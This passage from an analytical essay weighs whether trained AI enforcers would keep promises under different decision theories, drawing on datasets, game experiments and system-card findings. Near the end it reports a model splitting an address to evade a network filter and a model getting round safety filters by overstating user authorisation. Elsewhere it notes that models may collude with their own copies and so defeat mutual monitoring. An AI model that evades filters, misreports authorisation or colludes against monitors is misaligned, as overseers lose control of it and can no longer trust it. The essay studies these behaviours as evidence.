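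One rule with that effect is to refuse unfair offers only as often as necessary to make them unprofitable. If the exiles consider 20 fair and the enforcer offers 18.3, they need to refuse just under 2% of the time, because the enforcer then gains nothing by offering less than 20. If it offers 6, they need to refuse slightly more than 12% of the time. Small disagreements about fairness would then rarely lead to a fight. But the rule deters low offers only if the enforcer takes the exiles' policy into account when choosing its own. An enforcer that had committed itself to 6 without considering their policy would still offer 6, and about one time in eight the exiles would stay and fight.

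## Whether AI systems choose this way

A real enforcer would be a trained system, and how it treated the exiles would depend on its training, whichever decision theory is correct. Researchers can ask such a system which choices are rational, but a system that defends FDT in an essay could still take the exiles' property. They can also put it in a game and record what it does. It is much harder to test what it would do when nobody has authority over it, which is what the exiles need to know.

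### What models say is rational

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and his co-authors published a dataset of questions about problems like Newcomb's. Some questions test understanding, for example by asking what CDT would recommend. Others ask what the model would do where CDT and EDT disagree. Models that scored higher on the first kind gave the EDT answer more often on the second.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern among recent Claude models. When Anthropic let a model reason for longer, both its understanding and its agreement with EDT increased.

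Under EDT, an enforcer that has watched the exiles leave should seize, so on its own this trend is bad for them. But these models may not be following EDT. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose the answer they shared. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT against EDT, and it chose the FDT answer 10 times. Anthropic had no expert labels to check these conclusions against, but suggests that the model may lean towards FDT, which agrees with EDT on most of the questions.

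One transcript concerns XOR blackmail, a puzzle in which a perfect predictor sends you a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: you will pay $100 million, or there is a scandal that will cost you $150 million. Under EDT you pay, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. Under CDT and FDT you refuse, because paying can't prevent a scandal, and people who would pay get the letter whenever there is no scandal. Mythos 5 refused. It also identified Yudkowsky and Soares's paper as the puzzle's source and noted which answer the question seemed to expect, so it may have been repeating a position it had read. Anthropic adds that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its answer.

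None of the 102 transcripts tests how the model would choose when only an updateless theory favours keeping the guarantee, which is what the exiles most need to know. In every transcript, the model reported that either CDT or EDT recommended the same choice as FDT.

Emery Cooper sorted the questions on which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, did not fully agree with EDT. Cooper set aside those that also measured something else, which left 17, and updating changes EDT's answer on only two of them. One of the questions set aside asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her program will learn to behave more as CDT recommends. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. That answer counts as favouring CDT, though it may only reflect the model's view of an assistant's duties.

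*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT 100 times out of 100 when simply asked for a preference. Preferring FDT is not a promise to spare exiles, since an enforcer that follows FDT should seize whenever the exiles' departure did not depend on its policy.

### What models do in games

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine language models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and took ten samples at each level. When they did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the stated similarity rose, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating, reaching full cooperation between 60% and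 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher levels.

The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and seldom about the other player's welfare. Many of them treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player and mutual defection is worth 0, while a player who defects alone gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both players plan to cooperate, and the other player would match a switch to defection with probability *b*, switching is worth 2(1 − *b*) on average. Cooperating is worth 1, so it is better when *b* is above one half. Kundu and colleagues build an equilibrium theory on this idea and derive the same threshold for their own game.

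This result is more relevant to the pact between rival factions, whose enforcers might be copies of one model, than to the guarantee. Exiles are not copies of the enforcer, and they need it to recognise that their forecast depended on its policy.

Current models judge such connections poorly. In some trials, Kundu and colleagues told them that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Of the five models in these trials, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised that such a score was meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. Models also tended to rate another model as very similar to themselves after reading its reasoning, even on a difficult exam where the two gave very different answers.

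An enforcer with this weakness might spare exiles because it wrongly believed they had understood it. But the exiles couldn't count on this mistake for long. Kundu and colleagues warn that future models may examine the basis of similarity scores more critically.

Cooperation between similar models could also hurt the exiles. Anthropic points out that models inclined towards EDT might cooperate with their own copies without communicating, which would make it harder to use them to monitor one another. Exiles would face this risk if they asked a copy of the enforcer to inspect the enforcer.

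The players in these games choose simultaneously, before they have observed anything. Cooperation with a copy is therefore a poor guide to how a model would treat exiles it had watched leave. An agent that follows EDT would cooperate with the copy and still rob the exiles. Kundu and colleagues suggest games with several successive moves for future work.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tested language models in games where each player can see the other's source code. According to Lin and colleagues, the experiments relied mainly on prompting existing models and mostly used simple games with a table of payoffs. Exiles might use a language model to read a program the enforcer had published, but they would still have to judge whether the enforcer would run it after they had gone.

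None of these games tests whether a model keeps a promise once it would gain by breaking it. An experiment closer to the exile game would let the model make a promise, give it the benefit, and only then let it break its word. Researchers could base the exiles' forecasts on earlier runs of the same model and tell it how accurate they were. A model that followed UDT or FDT would keep the promise if the forecasts were right nine times in ten and break it if they were no better than chance. A model that valued promises enough would keep its word in both cases, while one that cared only about the payoffs and followed CDT or EDT would break it in both.

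### What training rewards

A model's view of decision theory can change as a side effect of training. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes an experiment that trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. In one version, each copy runs a market stall and must either hold its price or slash it. Holding counts as cooperating, and the payoffs are the ones given above.

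For each version, Kimi produced 16 answers at a time. The researchers scored each answer by its average result against the other 15, then used reinforcement learning to make answers with above-average scores more likely. If eight answers hold and eight slash, each answer that holds is scored against seven that hold and eight that slash, so it averages −1/15. Each answer that slashes is scored against eight that hold and seven that slash, so it averages 16/15. Slashing scores higher than holding in every mixed group, so training favours it, even though answers average 1 when all of them hold and 0 when all of them slash.

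After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to call CDT the correct decision theory. On 130 questions from the 2024 dataset, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved the other way. The effect depended on wording. In 20 attempts, Kimi never called cooperating with a twin irrational before training, but it did so 18 times afterwards. When the researchers instead asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, Kimi never said yes, before or after training. Exiles who asked an enforcer about its principles might get different answers depending on how they phrased the question.

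The researchers chose a set-up that would make the effect easy to observe. They think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models in quite this way, and they don't know how large the effect would be in ordinary training.

An enforcer could learn to seize by the same route. Suppose its developers train it on the exile game, and the exiles in each run decide whether to leave by looking at what the enforcer did in another run after hearing that they had left. If it keeps the guarantee in a fraction *k* of runs, its average payoff is

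*k* × [100*k* + 120(1 − *k*)]

The enforcer would do best if *k* were 1, meaning that it always kept its word. But among the runs in which the exiles left, seizure scores 120 and keeping the guarantee scores 100. Training that compares these runs makes seizure more common, until the exiles hardly ever leave.

The outcome could differ if the exiles read the enforcer's reasoning in the same run before deciding whether to leave. Comparing all the runs, including those in which the exiles stayed, would then favour keeping the promise whenever the exiles' accuracy was above 6/11. What the enforcer learned would therefore depend on whether its developers rewarded it for being trustworthy before the exiles left or only for what it gained afterwards.

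In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) prove results about idealised agents that predict their own actions along with everything else in their world. Such an agent treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence that similar agents will cooperate, so it reasons as EDT recommends. But these agents also keep updating on what they observe, so in the exile game they would presumably seize once they had seen the exiles go.

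### Agents built to choose by policy

Selection can also act on whole decision procedures instead of single choices. In the 2020 paper that compared FDT with reputation, Topper had FDT agents compete with agents that followed other theories in a simulated evolutionary environment. In Topper's view, the theory to use is the one that most effectively maximises expected utility.

Evolution of this kind could favour keeping promises, since keepers do much better than seizers on average when the exiles judge well. But the agents in such a contest follow their theories because a programmer wrote them to. Even if FDT agents took over the population, this would show only that their procedure does well in those games. It would not show that an agent free to revise its procedure would still keep its promise after receiving the benefit, or that ordinary training would produce such an agent.

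In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a working agent that evaluates policies. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents whose models of the world can't contain the whole truth. When such an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities, it considers a range of possibilities and chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome.

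In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box is worth 10α and taking both is worth 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent consistently took one box above that threshold and both boxes below it.

Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it didn't learn to do this from experience. They write that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". The agent also chose before seeing what was in the opaque box. The experiment therefore shows that a program can act on the link between its policy and a prediction, but it doesn't show that the program would give anything up after collecting the reward.

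The theory's rule for learning comes closer to what the exiles need. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent carries their value forward in a separate term, which helps keep its later choices consistent with its original plan. An enforcer that learned this way might still count the possibility that the exiles would have stayed. But the agent did no updating in the Newcomb test, and the rule reduces to ordinary updating when the agent has only ordinary probabilistic uncertainty.

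Aryal and colleagues tested learning in a game with two levers, where the more rewarding lever sometimes carried a risk of a catastrophic loss. When 99% of the worlds contained this trap, an ordinary Bayesian agent that began 99% sure there was none had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution left it much further from the best possible result. A bad prior might do less harm to an enforcer of this type, but nobody in these experiments made a decision by predicting whether the agent would keep a promise.

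In 2021, Bell and colleagues studied a common family of reinforcement learners, which estimate the value of each action. They showed that when rewards depend on the learner's policy, these learners can settle only on "ratifiable" policies, ones that still look best once everyone expects the learner to follow them. Keeping the guarantee is not ratifiable, just as it is not subgame perfect.

### Conduct when nobody can intervene

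Laboratory games give a model no real power over anyone, so the nearest evidence comes from cases where a rule got in the way of a model's task. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 needed figures from a web page but had been told not to access the internet directly, and a filter blocked its first attempt. After writing that it would check whether the network was reachable, it split the address into pieces to get past the filter. Anthropic's tool for turning internal activity into text described this step as a deliberate trick, though its descriptions can be wrong.

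Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety filters or broken permission checks while Anthropic's staff were using it, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to complete the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own.

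That would not reassure exiles if the ruler told the enforcer to raise money. The enforcer might then treat the guarantee as another obstacle, without considering whether its policy had affected the exiles' departure. Even if this happened rarely, the risk would add up over centuries.
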